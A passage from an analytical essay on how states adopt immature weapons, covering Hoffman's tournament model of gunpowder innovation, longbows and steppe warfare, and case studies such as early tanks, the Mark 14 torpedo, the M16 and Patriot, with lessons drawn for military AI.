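| What each ruler spends on effort | 25 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Expected gain before the fixed cost | 25 each | 25 each | 56.25 and 6.25 |

A ruler stays out of a war if his expected gain is smaller than the fixed cost of fighting. With a fixed cost of 10, two equal rulers fight, because each expects to be 15 ahead after that cost. A ruler whose effort costs three times as much as his rival's expects to gain only 6.25 before the fixed cost, so he gives way and the stronger ruler takes the prize without a war.

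Hoffman ties innovation to the two sides' total effort. He compares each unit of effort to drawing a straw from a pile, where the longest straw either side draws is the best improvement the war produces. Suppose each draw has a 2 percent chance of producing something useful. The two low-cost rulers make 50 draws between them and have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. The high-cost rulers fight just as readily but make only 12.5 draws between them, which lowers the chance to 22 percent. If the weaker ruler stays out, there is no war and neither side learns anything.

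Besides fighting often, rulers must therefore spend heavily, put the money into gunpowder weapons instead of older ones, and be able to copy what works. Hoffman argues that western Europe met all these conditions. Its states were small and close together, so invasions were cheap. Ideas also crossed borders easily. The emperor Charles V could not stop Nuremberg's gunsmiths from selling to his enemy, the king of France, and his son Philip II hired gunners from Flanders, France and Germany.

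One testable prediction of the model is that two rulers at war will spend the same amount however much their costs differ, as the fourth row of the table shows. Hoffman finds that France and Spain, and later France and Britain, did raise roughly equal taxes when they fought each other.

Asian history gives some support too. Hoffman noted in his 2006 paper that China invented gunpowder weapons while rival states were fighting over its territory. A single empire ruled China for most of the following centuries. Japanese gunners improved their tactics during the wars between clans, but the improvements ended when the Tokugawa family unified the country.

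His evidence from taxes is less convincing. In 1578 China's central government controlled taxes worth about 3.6 grams of silver per person, compared with 10.5 in England and 16.7 in France. Hoffman takes this as a sign that Chinese emperors found it politically harder to raise money. But the number of straws a ruler draws depends on total spending, and 175 million Chinese paid far more silver in total than England's few million people. The reasoning is also partly circular, because Hoffman treats heavy taxes as evidence that raising money was politically easy, and then uses that ease to explain the heavy taxes. He does give independent reasons for China's low taxes, including the threat of revolt and officials who kept part of the money.

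### Prices and critics

If war made gunmakers better at their work, weapons should have become cheaper compared with similar civilian goods. Hoffman compared English pistols with spades, which also combined wood and metal. Between the mid-sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries, the price of a pistol relative to a spade fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. Comparisons of this kind gave a median productivity gain of 1.1 percent a year, while productivity in most of the preindustrial economy grew by 0.1 percent a year or less.

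The prices are scarce, though. His 2006 paper has only twelve for English pistols over 150 years, and the small gain for French muskets could be zero. But prices also leave out improvements in quality, so a flintlock that cost as much as an old matchlock counts as no progress.

Eloranta (2016), an economic historian who reviewed the book very favourably, had three reservations. He thought Hoffman paid too little attention to how rulers financed their wars, since cheap loans from domestic merchants gave the Dutch and British a large advantage. He found the suggested link to the Industrial Revolution hard to verify. He also thought the tournament complemented explanations from geography and natural resources instead of replacing them.

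### A weapon that could still improve

Hoffman's model suggests that a poor weapon can be worth adopting because it may have more room to improve than the good one. A bow can release only the energy the archer puts into it. By the time of the *Mary Rose*, English archers were drawing about as much weight as a trained body could manage, and bowyers had centuries of experience. Guns drew their energy from powder, so gunmakers and armies could still look for better powder, locks, barrels and drill.

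An immature weapon can take decades to match an established one. Suppose a gun is 60 percent as effective as a bow and improves by 1.5 percent a year, while the bow stays the same. The gun matches the bow after 34 years. If it improves by only 0.6 percent a year, it takes 85 years.

The Graz trials don't rule out learning through use. Kalaus found no important ballistic improvement between the sixteenth century and the eighteenth, but guns can improve in other ways. Hoffman estimates that a French infantryman fired 0.2 successful shots a minute in 1600, averaged over all foot soldiers, including pikemen, and 2 in 1750. Three changes explain the tenfold gain. Bayonets replaced pikes, so every man carried a gun instead of two in five, a factor of 2.5. The misfire rate fell from a half to a third, a factor of 1.3. Paper cartridges and better ramrods let men load three times as fast. None of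 this changed how the ball flew, so the Graz tests, which used fixed frames and electric ignition, could not have detected it.

There is little doubt that there was a gain, but its size depends on Hoffman's assumptions. In 2006 he assumed two shots a minute for 1750 instead of three, and his figures then implied a gain of seven to thirteen times.

The timing is a bigger problem, since most of this improvement came after 1600, when western European infantry had already given up the bow. It helps explain why nobody went back to archery, but a captain choosing weapons in 1500 could not have known about it. Even if he had guessed, he would have had little reason to pay for it. In the simplest form of Hoffman's model, both sides can copy the best idea from the last war, so if a ruler put up with bad guns for a generation, his enemy would get the good ones too. Putting up with them is worthwhile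 only where something hinders copying, such as distance or a shortage of skilled workers.

The best evidence of early learning comes from Frankfurt. Between 1399 and 1431 the city bought large numbers of handguns, small cannon that Hoffman calls "not very effective". Metalworkers gradually learned to make them with less copper. After allowing for wages and the price of copper, Hoffman estimates that productivity grew 3 percent a year, enough to cut the cost by about three-fifths over the period. Using less copper must have been risky, since full-sized cannon often exploded during testing. A manuscript from about 1411 contains a warning that the gunner should stand ten or twenty steps behind the piece.

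These gains came from making guns and may not have required any fighting. Nobody knows whether Frankfurt's magistrates expected the guns to get better. They had walls to defend, and a weapon that was somewhat useful from behind a wall was worth buying as it was. The chance of improvement therefore better explains why states that bought early guns later succeeded than why they bought them.

### Longbows and the fear of revolt

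England was the only country that relied heavily on the longbow, though its neighbours had good reason to adopt the weapon. By Allen and Leeson's account, some 15,000 Scots attacked 8,000 English on a hilltop at Halidon Hill in 1333. Archers shot them down as they climbed, and the English lost fourteen men. Such medieval figures are unreliable, but English armies with longbows kept beating larger forces until the 1420s. France and Scotland still relied on the crossbow, which Allen and Leeson regard as inferior.

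They argue that French and Scottish rulers feared their own subjects. Once a king had trained much of the population to use a cheap weapon, a rebellious noble could raise an army from the same men. The crossbow carried less of this danger. They argue that only England was stable enough for its kings to take the risk, and they support this with comparisons of political stability, wealth and reliance on each weapon.

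The French chronicler Jean Juvénal des Ursins gives the theory some direct support. He wrote that under Charles VI (reigned 1380–1422), Frenchmen became so skilled at archery that the nobles grew afraid and the king stopped the practice.

England is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of revolt decided whether rulers promoted the longbow. Readers commenting on *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision* (2016), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, pointed to the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, Henry IV's seizure of the throne in 1399 and the Wars of the Roses. They are not specialists, but the archery laws support their objection. Richard II ordered his subjects to practise in 1389, eight years after rebels had occupied London. Henry IV, a noble who had overthrown Richard, did the same in 1410 and threatened offenders with six days in prison. Both kings had more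 reason than most to fear revolt. Scotland fits poorly too, since its parliament ordered archery practice in 1457 and condemned golf as a distraction.

Allen and Leeson could answer that stability is relative, and that English kings inherited a country already full of archers. But in that case, the long training time explains much without any fear of revolt. A French king who began training archers in 1350 would have waited years for his first good ones, while his enemy already had thousands.

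The theory is more useful for thinking about guns. Rulers who had avoided the longbow had no reserve of archers to lose, and a gun, like a crossbow, came from a workshop that a king or town could watch. This may have made guns more welcome in France than in England, though nobody has shown that French kings reasoned this way.

### Horsemen and the steppe

In *Firearms* (2003), the military historian Kenneth Chase looked instead at foreign enemies. He argued that early guns were useful against infantry and fortified towns but of little use against the nomads of the steppe, the grasslands that run from Ukraine to Mongolia. Nomads had no towns to besiege, so an army had to chase them on horseback, and a rider could hardly use any early gun except a pistol, which had a very short range. China therefore had little reason to develop guns, and states in eastern Europe and the Middle East had less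 reason than those in the west.

Hoffman thinks this fits his model, in which a ruler who must pay for horse archers as well as gunners has less to spend on guns and so makes fewer discoveries. He adds that a state's enemies depend on politics as well as geography. For example, he argues that if China had broken up, its coastal states would have fought each other instead of nomads.

Russia is a good test of Chase's argument because its rulers fought both kinds of enemy. Ostrowski collected the few published musters, which list the weapons cavalrymen brought.

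| Cavalry muster | Bows | Firearms |
|---|---|---|
| Kashira, 1556 | 23% | one man in 446 |
| Serpukhov, 1556 | 7% | none |
| Kolomna, 1577 | 94% | none |
| Prince Lvov's regiment, 1645 | 12% | 74% |
| Staroriazan, 1649 | 62% | 38% |
| South-western districts, 1687 | 10% | 87% |

The percentages vary too much to show how fast the whole cavalry changed. At Kashira, nearly two-thirds of the men brought no weapon. But firearms were almost absent before 1600 and common by the 1640s.

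Ostrowski attributes the change to tactics and to the difficulty of maintaining a large force of trained horse archers. Russian cavalrymen had once fought like their Tatar opponents, riding in to shoot and then retreating to draw the enemy into an ambush. In the seventeenth century Russia also faced Sweden's infantry, the hussars (heavy cavalry) of Poland-Lithuania and the Ottoman army, and it rebuilt its own army around foot soldiers. The cavalry now guarded the infantry and supply wagons and charged with swords, so they could manage with pistols.

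The new army then did badly on the steppe. In 1687 and 1689 Prince Vasilii Golitsyn led more than 100,000 men across at least 500 kilometres of grassland against the Crimean Tatars. In 1687 the Tatars let him advance and burned the grass, and he turned back because his horses had no fodder. Two years later he reached the edge of the Crimea, where he found a seven-kilometre trench and no water. In 1555 an older-style Russian force less than a tenth the size of Golitsyn's had lost to the Tatars but had hurt them badly.

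This supports Chase, with the qualification that hunger and thirst defeated Golitsyn, not Tatar arrows, and a slow army of archers with the same wagons would have failed too. Ostrowski probably overrates the bow, because some of the ranges he cites, of 600 yards and more, come from archers shooting for distance rather than at an enemy.

One witness, Sir Jerome Horsey, an English agent in Moscow, did claim that guns worked against Tatars. He wrote that 1,200 Scottish prisoners armed with guns did better service than 12,000 Russians with bows. But Ostrowski shows that Horsey's own account mentions only 85 Scots, and suspects that Horsey was joining in the English quarrel over the longbow. His claim is therefore poor evidence against Chase.

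China under the Qing, the Manchu dynasty that ruled from 1644 to 1912, is harder to explain. Its armies used cannon and muskets against the Zunghars, a Mongol people of the western steppe, beat them at Jao Modo in 1696 and destroyed their state in the 1750s. Guns could clearly help on the steppe if the army brought enough food, and the Zunghars had guns too. Yet the dynasty kept training its men in mounted archery, and its military examinations tested candidates with the bow until 1901.

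Chase's argument cannot explain this, because the most dangerous nomads had gone by 1760. Better performance cannot explain it either, since the army already had muskets. The emperors valued archery partly as a sign of Manchu identity. It set the bannermen, the hereditary soldiers on whom the dynasty depended, apart from the Chinese majority. Allen and Leeson are at least right that rulers choose weapons with their own subjects in mind. Hoffman's model explains the rest, since after 1760 the Qing had no rival strong enough to make their conservatism dangerous until Britain attacked in 1839.

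### Money and the capacity to reorganise

A ruler may want a new weapon and still be unable to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it, a theory he called "adoption capacity". Expensive innovations with no civilian use spread slowly. Innovations that require new kinds of units and careers favour forces that are used to experimenting and not too attached to one way of fighting. States that cannot adopt an innovation may look for a counter to it, ally with a state that has it or stay out of the contest.

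Horowitz worked from modern cases, including aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, but Russia's experience with muskets fits his theory, because buying the guns was easier than keeping the regiments that used them. In 1631 the tsar's agents went abroad to buy 10,000 muskets, and recruiters hired about 3,800 foreign soldiers. By 1634 Russia had ten regiments of the new type, with 17,000 men. Then it failed to take Smolensk from Poland, disbanded the regiments and dismissed the foreign officers. It did not try again seriously until the 1650s, when the share of troops in such regiments rose from 7 percent to 79 percent in twelve years.

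Skilled work was just as hard to move. In the eighteenth century a Swiss founder working for the French perfected a way of boring cannon from solid metal. When Spain wanted the method, he contracted to bring a whole group of workmen and obtained the right to impose heavy penalties on any who left.

The theory is better at explaining which militaries can adopt a weapon than which ones will. The Qing had money and a capable army but no pressing reason to adopt new weapons. A full account has to consider both whether a rival makes delay dangerous and whether the army can change.

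### Which states will press on with AI

Noahpinion's argument that states have no real choice about AI is therefore too general. A state has little choice if it faces a strong rival that has already made the weapon work. Other states can wait, as many did with guns, and buy later from whoever has learned to make the weapon work.

Ukraine is in the first position. In the tournament model, a ruler whose effort costs three times as much as his rival's may give way, but this assumes that both sides value the prize equally. An invaded country usually values its survival more than the invader values the conquest. If the prizes differ, each side's effort is proportional to the value it puts on the prize divided by its cost of effort (P/c), so a defender with three times the attacker's costs and three times its stake makes the same effort. Russia and Ukraine both have reason to keep trying new weapons,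 including AI-guided drones.

The United States and China are also strong rivals, which may affect how cautious they are, but they are not at war with each other. They learn mostly from research, exercises and wars fought by others. Hoffman found that research overtook learning through war in Europe only after 1800, so his tournament model describes the front in Ukraine better than it describes the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

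Chase's question about enemies also applies to AI. A guidance module that follows a truck across a field is suited to fighting an enemy with vehicles and radio jammers. It offers little against guerrillas who live among civilians and travel in ordinary cars. Israel built Lavender for an enemy of that kind, and the system's scores for individual people would be of no use against an armoured brigade. A state that prepares for one opponent may have the wrong army for another, as Golitsyn did.

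Horowitz's theory suggests that different kinds of AI will spread at different speeds. A $100 module for a drone that a brigade already flies requires almost no reorganisation. Software that gathers reports from every sensor and passes targets to every gun changes who makes which decisions, so a rich army may take longer to adopt it than a poor army takes to adopt the module. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz argued that systems with commercial origins would spread fast and give their first users only a short lead. Ukrainian firms' use of free image-recognition software fits this argument.

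States can learn more without war than enthusiasts suggest. Frankfurt's metalworkers learned to save copper in the workshop, and a drone company can cut its costs in the same way. Engineers can measure on a test range how far away a drone locks on to a truck, but they cannot test it against decoys the enemy has not yet designed. Ukrainian firms learn about new decoys from footage of the front. An army that captures one of their drones gets the hardware but not necessarily the footage, so the firms' lead may last longer than a gunsmith's did. The lessons from the front also go out of date quickly, and some will apply only to Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields.

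Learning through use also requires the user to find out when the weapon has failed. An arquebusier heard the misfire, and a drone pilot can often see on his screen that he has missed. An officer who approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds may never discover that the man was not a militant, especially if the strike kills him and nobody investigates. An army that lacks this information could use such a system for years and get no better at choosing targets.

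## Modern weapons fielded before they worked

People study early firearms because firearms succeeded. Weapons that armies tried and dropped leave fewer records and attract fewer historians, so a reader who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how often early adoption succeeds. Suppose armies fielded 100 immature weapons over the centuries and 20 eventually worked. If historians wrote about 18 of the successes but only 10 of the failures, their readers would conclude that 18 in 28, or nearly two-thirds, had succeeded, when the true rate was one in five. This error is called selection bias. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, notes that people hear little about an innovation once experience has shown it was not worth the trouble.

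A fairer record has to include weapons that went to war with serious faults, and armies that reorganised around technology that never arrived.

### Tanks at Flers-Courcelette

By 1916 machine guns and barbed wire had stopped almost every attack on the Western Front. In response, the British developed the tank, an armoured vehicle on caterpillar tracks that could crush wire and cross trenches. Early that year a prototype did both on a test course at Hatfield Park, north of London, and the army ordered 100 tanks, then raised the order to 150. Nobody knew how long the engines and tracks would last on ground broken up by months of shelling, or how crews would work with infantry.

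Ernest Swinton, an officer who had helped originate the tank, wrote in February 1916 that the army should keep tanks secret until it could use them in one large attack. Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the British armies in France, used them sooner. His offensive on the Somme had caused well over 200,000 casualties since July and gained little ground, and he wanted anything that might help before the autumn rains.

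Haig had 49 tanks for the attack on 15 September, and only about 32 reached their starting points. Of these, nine broke down, five got stuck, nine fell behind the infantry and nine pushed ahead as planned. Historians agree that most of the tanks failed to do their job, though their counts differ slightly. Each tank's crew of eight worked in engine fumes and great heat, and it took four of them to steer.

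The crews and the people who could fix the tanks learned of the faults right away. Albert Stern, who ran tank production, visited Haig's headquarters within days, and Haig asked for about 1,000 more tanks. The Mark IV of 1917 had better armour, and one man could steer the Mark V of 1918. At Cambrai in November 1917, some 378 fighting tanks attacked together, much as Swinton had wanted. That day 71 broke down and 43 got stuck, a total of 30 percent, compared with 44 percent of the tanks that started at Flers. Reliability was still poor at Amiens in August 1918, where the British sent in about 414 tanks on the first day and had six fit to fight on the fifth.

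Revealing the tank at Flers did only modest harm, though critics have called its use there premature because it gave the secret away for a small gain. German commanders mostly dismissed the tank and built only about twenty of their own, and the British still surprised them at Cambrai. Haig's decision to use tanks at Flers also gave engineers more than a year of battlefield experience before the first large tank attack. But he could have learned how quickly the tanks broke down by testing them for a few days on shelled ground behind his own lines.

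### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines went to war in December 1941 with the Mark 14, a steam torpedo carrying about a quarter of a ton of explosive. The US Navy had been developing it and its parts since the 1920s. Its most advanced part was the Mark 6 exploder, which was supposed to sense a ship's magnetism and set off the charge underneath the hull. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* explains that designers wanted to avoid the armour and watertight compartments that protected the sides of large warships. The exploder was also meant to go off if the torpedo struck the hull.

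The navy had tested the exploder against a real ship only twice before the war, both times in 1926, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. One torpedo sank an old submarine and the other passed beneath it without exploding. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. Torpedoes were expensive and peacetime budgets were small, so the navy never ran the dozens of trials that would have narrowed the range.

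The Mark 14 had three faults, and each one hid the next. It ran about 10 feet deeper than its setting, partly because the navy had calibrated it with practice heads lighter than the real warhead. A torpedo that passed too far below a ship gave the magnetic exploder little to detect. The exploder was also unreliable, probably because the earth's magnetic field is different in the Pacific than off Rhode Island, where the navy had developed it. Once submariners corrected the depth and switched off the magnetic part, more torpedoes struck hulls, which revealed that the contact mechanism often jammed in a square hit.

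Submarine captains were the first to notice the torpedo's faults, but the Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed it, tended to blame their aim. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had his men fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Albany, in Western Australia. The torpedoes were set to run at 10 feet, but the holes in the net were much deeper. The bureau accepted that August that they ran too deep. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, orders to disable the magnetic exploder did not come until June 1943. By then many captains were leaving port with the exploder on, as ordered, and switching it off once they were out of sight of land. They were probably right, but each secret change made the official record of the exploder's performance less useful.

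The last fault became apparent in July 1943, when the submarine *Tinosa* fired at a crippled tanker from an almost perfect position and eleven torpedoes failed to explode. Lockwood's staff then used a crane to drop concrete-filled warheads onto a steel plate. About seven in ten exploders failed when the warhead hit squarely, and far fewer failed when it hit at an angle. The repair, chiefly a lighter firing pin, reached the fleet in September 1943, 21 months after the United States entered the war.

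The Naval Submarine League argues that faults in a fairly new weapon were normal and that the scandal was the ordnance establishment's refusal to check the complaints quickly. Germany's navy had similar trouble early in the war, and its submarine commander, Karl Dönitz, called the testing methods "criminal". The Mark 14 is the clearest case of premature adoption here. The US Navy had to fight with the torpedoes it owned in December 1941, but it had had fifteen years to run simple tests with nets and dropped warheads.

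### The M16 in Vietnam

The M16 began as the AR-15, a commercial rifle that was lighter than the army's standard M14 and fired a smaller, faster bullet. In a 1958 trial with four rifles of each type, the AR-15 malfunctioned less often than the M14, even though it had been in development for less than a year and the M14 for about ten. Both rifles malfunctioned too often to be acceptable.

The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), an internal inquiry that examined more than 3,500 documents, gives the fullest account of how the army adopted the M16. In 1963 the army bought the rifle in limited numbers for airborne troops and special forces. It did little formal testing because it expected a more advanced weapon to replace the M14. American combat troops arrived in Vietnam in 1965 and wanted more automatic fire for close-range fighting. In December 1965 the army approved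 the M16 for its infantry battalions there. The panel concluded that by then there was no time for thorough testing.

Meanwhile the army had changed the gunpowder. The manufacturer of the original powder could not meet the required combination of bullet speed and chamber pressure in mass production, so in 1964 the army approved a substitute called ball powder. Engineers tested it but did not measure its effect on the rifle's rate of fire. The new powder made some rifles fire about 960 rounds a minute, above the design limit of 850. At that speed the moving parts bounced and the rifles jammed more often.

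Colt, the manufacturer, had warned an inter-service committee about the higher rate of fire in March 1964. It later told the army that more than half of its new rifles would fail the acceptance test if they had to be tested with both powders. The army let Colt keep testing with the old powder. Troops fired 99 million rounds in Vietnam up to September 1966, and 89 million of them contained the new powder.

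In army trials in 1965 and 1966, the M16 jammed or otherwise stopped about 20.6 times per 1,000 rounds, compared with 4.8 for the M14. At that rate, a soldier could expect about two stoppages in every five 20-round magazines. The samples were small, and one faulty M16 appeared in several of the trials. The army and other services ran about 250 tests of the rifle, but only two in the tropics, the only place where troops were using it in combat.

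The worst malfunction was a failure to extract, when the empty cartridge case stuck in the chamber. Soldiers often had to clear it under fire by pushing a cleaning rod down the barrel. The main causes were corroded chambers, worn parts and poor cleaning, and the army had made good cleaning difficult. The Air Force had recognized by 1963 that the rifle needed a special chamber brush, but the army did not sign a contract for one until May 1966. Of the more than 2,000 men the panel questioned in early 1968, 24 percent had received no M16 training before they reached Vietnam.

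The army command in Vietnam asked for technical help with the M16 rifle in October 1966, and the experts sent mainly blamed bad maintenance. Soldiers also complained in letters to their parents, who passed them to members of Congress, as the journalist James Fallows recounts in *M-16 A Bureaucratic Horror Story*, an essay on RallyPoint. In May 1967 a congressman read out a Marine's claim that jammed rifles had caused almost all the American deaths in the battle for Hill 881. One Marine could hardly have known that, but the letter made the rifle a national controversy, according to the History Channel's *This Day In History*.

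A House subcommittee under Richard Ichord had begun work earlier that month. Its members visited Vietnam in June and interviewed men there. At least half had experienced serious malfunctions, and about half wanted the M14 back. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967), published in October, lists 31 findings and recommendations. One finding was that officials' failure to fix the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

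The army's panel answered every one of the subcommittee's findings. It agreed with 16, including those on the acceptance tests and the shortage of cleaning equipment, and rejected 10, including the one on negligence. The subcommittee called the powder the main cause of the malfunctions. The panel accepted that this was true of malfunctions overall, but not of the failures to extract, which nobody had traced to the powder. Those failures did the most harm, so the panel's account better explains why men died, although the army was judging its own conduct.

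The repairs came in stages. A heavier buffer, which slowed the mechanism, went into production in December 1966. A chrome-plated chamber that resisted corrosion followed in September 1967, 21 months after the army decided to issue the rifle widely. The army learned little from the front during this period. It sent twelve rifles with chromed chambers to Vietnam for trial, but a technical team that went to check on them in May 1967 could find only two and got no useful data.

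By 1968 the rifle malfunctioned about 3.4 times per 1,000 rounds, or roughly once in fifteen magazines. Most soldiers rated it highly, though many still had doubts. Versions of it remained in service for decades. The army was probably right to want a light automatic rifle in Vietnam, but a few weeks of test firing in Panama, with the powder soldiers were using, would have exposed much of the trouble.

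### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based air-defence system, fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. It had been in service for about twenty years when American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, but there it had the unusual task of stopping Iraqi ballistic missiles while many friendly aircraft were in the air.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot crews had stopped eight of the nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and probably the ninth. But Patriot also shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, after classifying it as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, after classifying it as a ballistic missile. The two incidents killed three aircrew. In a third incident, a US pilot attacked a Patriot radar, thinking it was part of an enemy battery.

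Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the first thirty days, about 4,500 for every missile. Two wrongful shoot-downs in that many flights is one in 20,500. At that rate, testers would need to watch about 61,000 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, so no affordable trial could have measured the failure directly.

Testers could have found its causes, though, and had already found one. Mode IV, the system in which friendly aircraft identified themselves by answering a coded radio signal, had performed badly in many training exercises before the war. The board was "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a proper repair. It also blamed poor links between Patriot batteries and other radars, which could leave a crew isolated, and a largely automatic operating procedure. The army had designed that procedure for heavy missile attacks and trained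 the operators to trust the software, which encouraged automation bias.

The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing Mode IV and setting safe routes for returning aircraft. It expected Patriot to evolve into a new system, MEADS, by about 2015, but the Pentagon decided in 2011 not to field MEADS. American forces did not retire Mode IV until around 2020. This known fault took longer to fix than those of the torpedo and the rifle, perhaps because it harmed few people. The operators were in no danger from their own mistake, and there were no further deaths after April 2003 to make the repair urgent.

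Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, use the case as a warning, noting that Patriot was a mature system with one narrow job and decades of testing, whereas the Pentagon now wants to field general-purpose language models within 30 days of their release. They also write that operators had no way to question the sensors. This goes further than the board's public summary, which faults the displays, software and training but does not suggest that operators were unable to intervene.

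### Two reorganisations that failed

An army takes a larger risk when it redesigns its units around a technology, because it may lose abilities it already had. The US Army undertook such a redesign twice in fifty years.

In 1956 the US Army began converting its infantry and airborne divisions to the "Pentomic" pattern. Planners expected both sides to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield, so they wanted units that could scatter to avoid being hit and gather quickly to attack. They replaced each division's three regiments with five battle groups. The army also had a political motive. President Eisenhower was spending heavily on nuclear bombers and missiles, and General Maxwell Taylor, the army's chief of staff, needed to show that soldiers had a place in atomic war.

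The Pentomic division depended on radios, armoured carriers and small nuclear weapons that the army did not yet have in sufficient numbers. According to *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025), the battle groups were too small to keep fighting for long, and the command posts were too scattered to direct them. These faults emerged in exercises and caused no battle deaths, because no Pentomic division fought a war. The army began to replace the design in 1961. The United States kept thousands of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe for decades, so Plummer's claim that it soon abandoned their use needs some qualification. Its leaders did stop assuming that they would use these weapons early in every war.

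Future Combat Systems, which entered full development in 2003, was meant to equip fast-moving brigades with light vehicles, drones, robots and sensors on a single network. The vehicles would have thin armour because the network was supposed to find the enemy first. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, arguing that their design did not reflect what soldiers had learned from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. By then the army had spent at least $19 billion on the programme.

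The programme's managers had discouraged bad news. A study by the research organisation RAND, quoted in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, found that they believed they "needed to maintain a positive attitude" instead of dwelling on problems. The essay traces this to the American military's "can-do" culture, which helps soldiers persevere but makes it harder for engineers to report that something will not work.

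### Starting before the technology is ready

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, warned about Future Combat Systems for years. In 2008, five years into development, it judged that only two of the programme's 44 critical technologies had reached the maturity they should have had at the start.

The same pattern appears across the Pentagon's purchases. In its 2005 review of major weapon programmes, the GAO found that research and development costs had risen by an average of about 10 percent in programmes that began development with mature technologies and about 40 percent in those that did not. Delays in the second group were roughly twice as long.

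The auditors' comparison is better evidence than a handful of famous failures because it included both successful and unsuccessful programmes. It does not prove that immaturity caused the extra cost, since the most ambitious projects tend to start with the least mature technology and might have overrun anyway. Cost is also an incomplete measure of whether a weapon was worth having. In 1977 the GAO criticised the proposal for what became GPS, arguing that its users had not formally established a need for it. Receivers were still heavy and awkward in the 1991 Gulf War, but American forces now worry that they depend on GPS too much.

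### The danger of waiting too long

Plummer, a former army officer who works for an advocacy group on AI policy, uses the Pentomic divisions and Future Combat Systems to argue that the US military should not reorganise around AI yet. He would use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration, and test it hard in field experiments. He would delay new formations and doctrine until operators trust the systems. He thinks the Pentagon's slowness has kept it from acting too soon on its enthusiasm.

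The argument does not count against AI that needs little reorganisation, such as Ukraine's guidance modules. Plummer's examples are also mostly failures, but the same army and air force spent the 1970s and 1980s building precision weapons, stealth aircraft and battle networks, and used them to defeat Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991.

Militaries also fear adopting weapons too late, and American soldiers have had reason to. The army's M16 panel opened its history with a list of rifles that came too late. In the Civil War, ordnance officers made little use of repeating rifles because they considered them unreliable, and the army tested the best-known one, the Spencer, only after President Lincoln ordered it to. In 1873 the army chose a single-shot breech-loader, 32 years after Prussia first adopted one and while European armies were changing to repeaters. At the Little Bighorn in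 1876, George Custer's men had single-shot carbines, while some of the warriors who destroyed his force had repeating rifles. In 1898 the army's Krag rifle was no match for the Mausers of the Spanish defenders at San Juan Hill.

Custer was also badly outnumbered, so his carbines were at most part of the reason he lost. More importantly, the breech-loader and the Mauser had already proved themselves in other armies. Being slow to buy a weapon that works is a different mistake from refusing one that does not work yet, and only the Spencer comes close to being an example of the second. The examples therefore support watching foreign armies closely and buying a weapon quickly once it succeeds, more than they support fielding one before it is reliable.

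### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Main fault | Did the users suffer the failures? | Did reports reach the designers? | Did it mature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, 1916 | Unreliable; untested on shelled ground | Yes | Yes, within days | Yes, though still fragile in 1918 |
| Mark 14 torpedo, 1941 | Unreliable; hardly tested with live warheads | Yes | Yes, but the designers doubted them | Yes, by September 1943 |
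| M16 rifle, 1965 | Unreliable; barely tested in the tropics | Yes | Slowly, and partly through Congress | Yes, by about 1968 |
| Patriot, 2003 | Unreliable at identifying friendly aircraft | No, allied aircrew did | Yes, before the war, from exercises | Partly; repairs took well over a decade |
| Pentomic divisions, 1956 | Inferior in conventional war; its equipment was not ready | No, they never fought | Yes, from exercises | No, the army replaced them from 1961 |
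| Future Combat Systems, 2003 | Technology not ready | No, the brigades never entered service | Yes, from auditors and from wars fought with other equipment | No, cancelled in 2009 |

The four weapons that went to war were unreliable and insufficiently tested, but none was simply inferior to what it replaced. The M16 had advantages over the M14, and tanks could do something nothing else could. An army can correct unreliability and lack of testing without giving up the weapon. The early hand gun was harder to fix because it was probably inferior as well.

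Users who suffer from a weapon's failures have a strong reason to report them, but their reports did not guarantee a quick repair. The torpedo and the rifle each took 21 months to fix. In both cases the experts first blamed the men using the weapon. They were partly right about the rifle, which made the other causes easier to overlook. The tank's designers acted on similar complaints sooner, but their problem was harder and they had not solved it when the war ended.

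These armies could have learned beforehand, and with little loss, much of what they learned in battle. Testing could have shown how often a tank's engine failed, though only war could show how the Germans would respond to tanks.

The comparison cannot show how often early adoption goes wrong. These cases are well known and easy to study because they caused scandals that led to inquiries, and weapons that work rarely prompt inquiries. The army panel's count roughly corrects for this bias. Of eight standard American rifles since the Revolution, at least three caused great controversy. But controversy did not always mean failure, because one of the three, the M1 Garand, turned out to be the best general-issue rifle of the Second World War.

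All six cases are also British or American. Both countries publish inquiries, and a state that hides its failures will seem to have had fewer. The cases cannot show what would have happened if an army had waited. More Americans might have died in Vietnam with the M14 than with a faulty M16. The panel believed that the new rifle's firepower helped units repel attacks despite its malfunctions, but nobody has measured the difference.

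The list also leaves out weapons that wasted money but failed before any soldier had to rely on them. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun, then cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. The Air Force's airborne laser, which a former Secretary of the Air Force had suggested might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip, went into storage in 2011.

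## How well battlefield AI works and how fast it is being fielded

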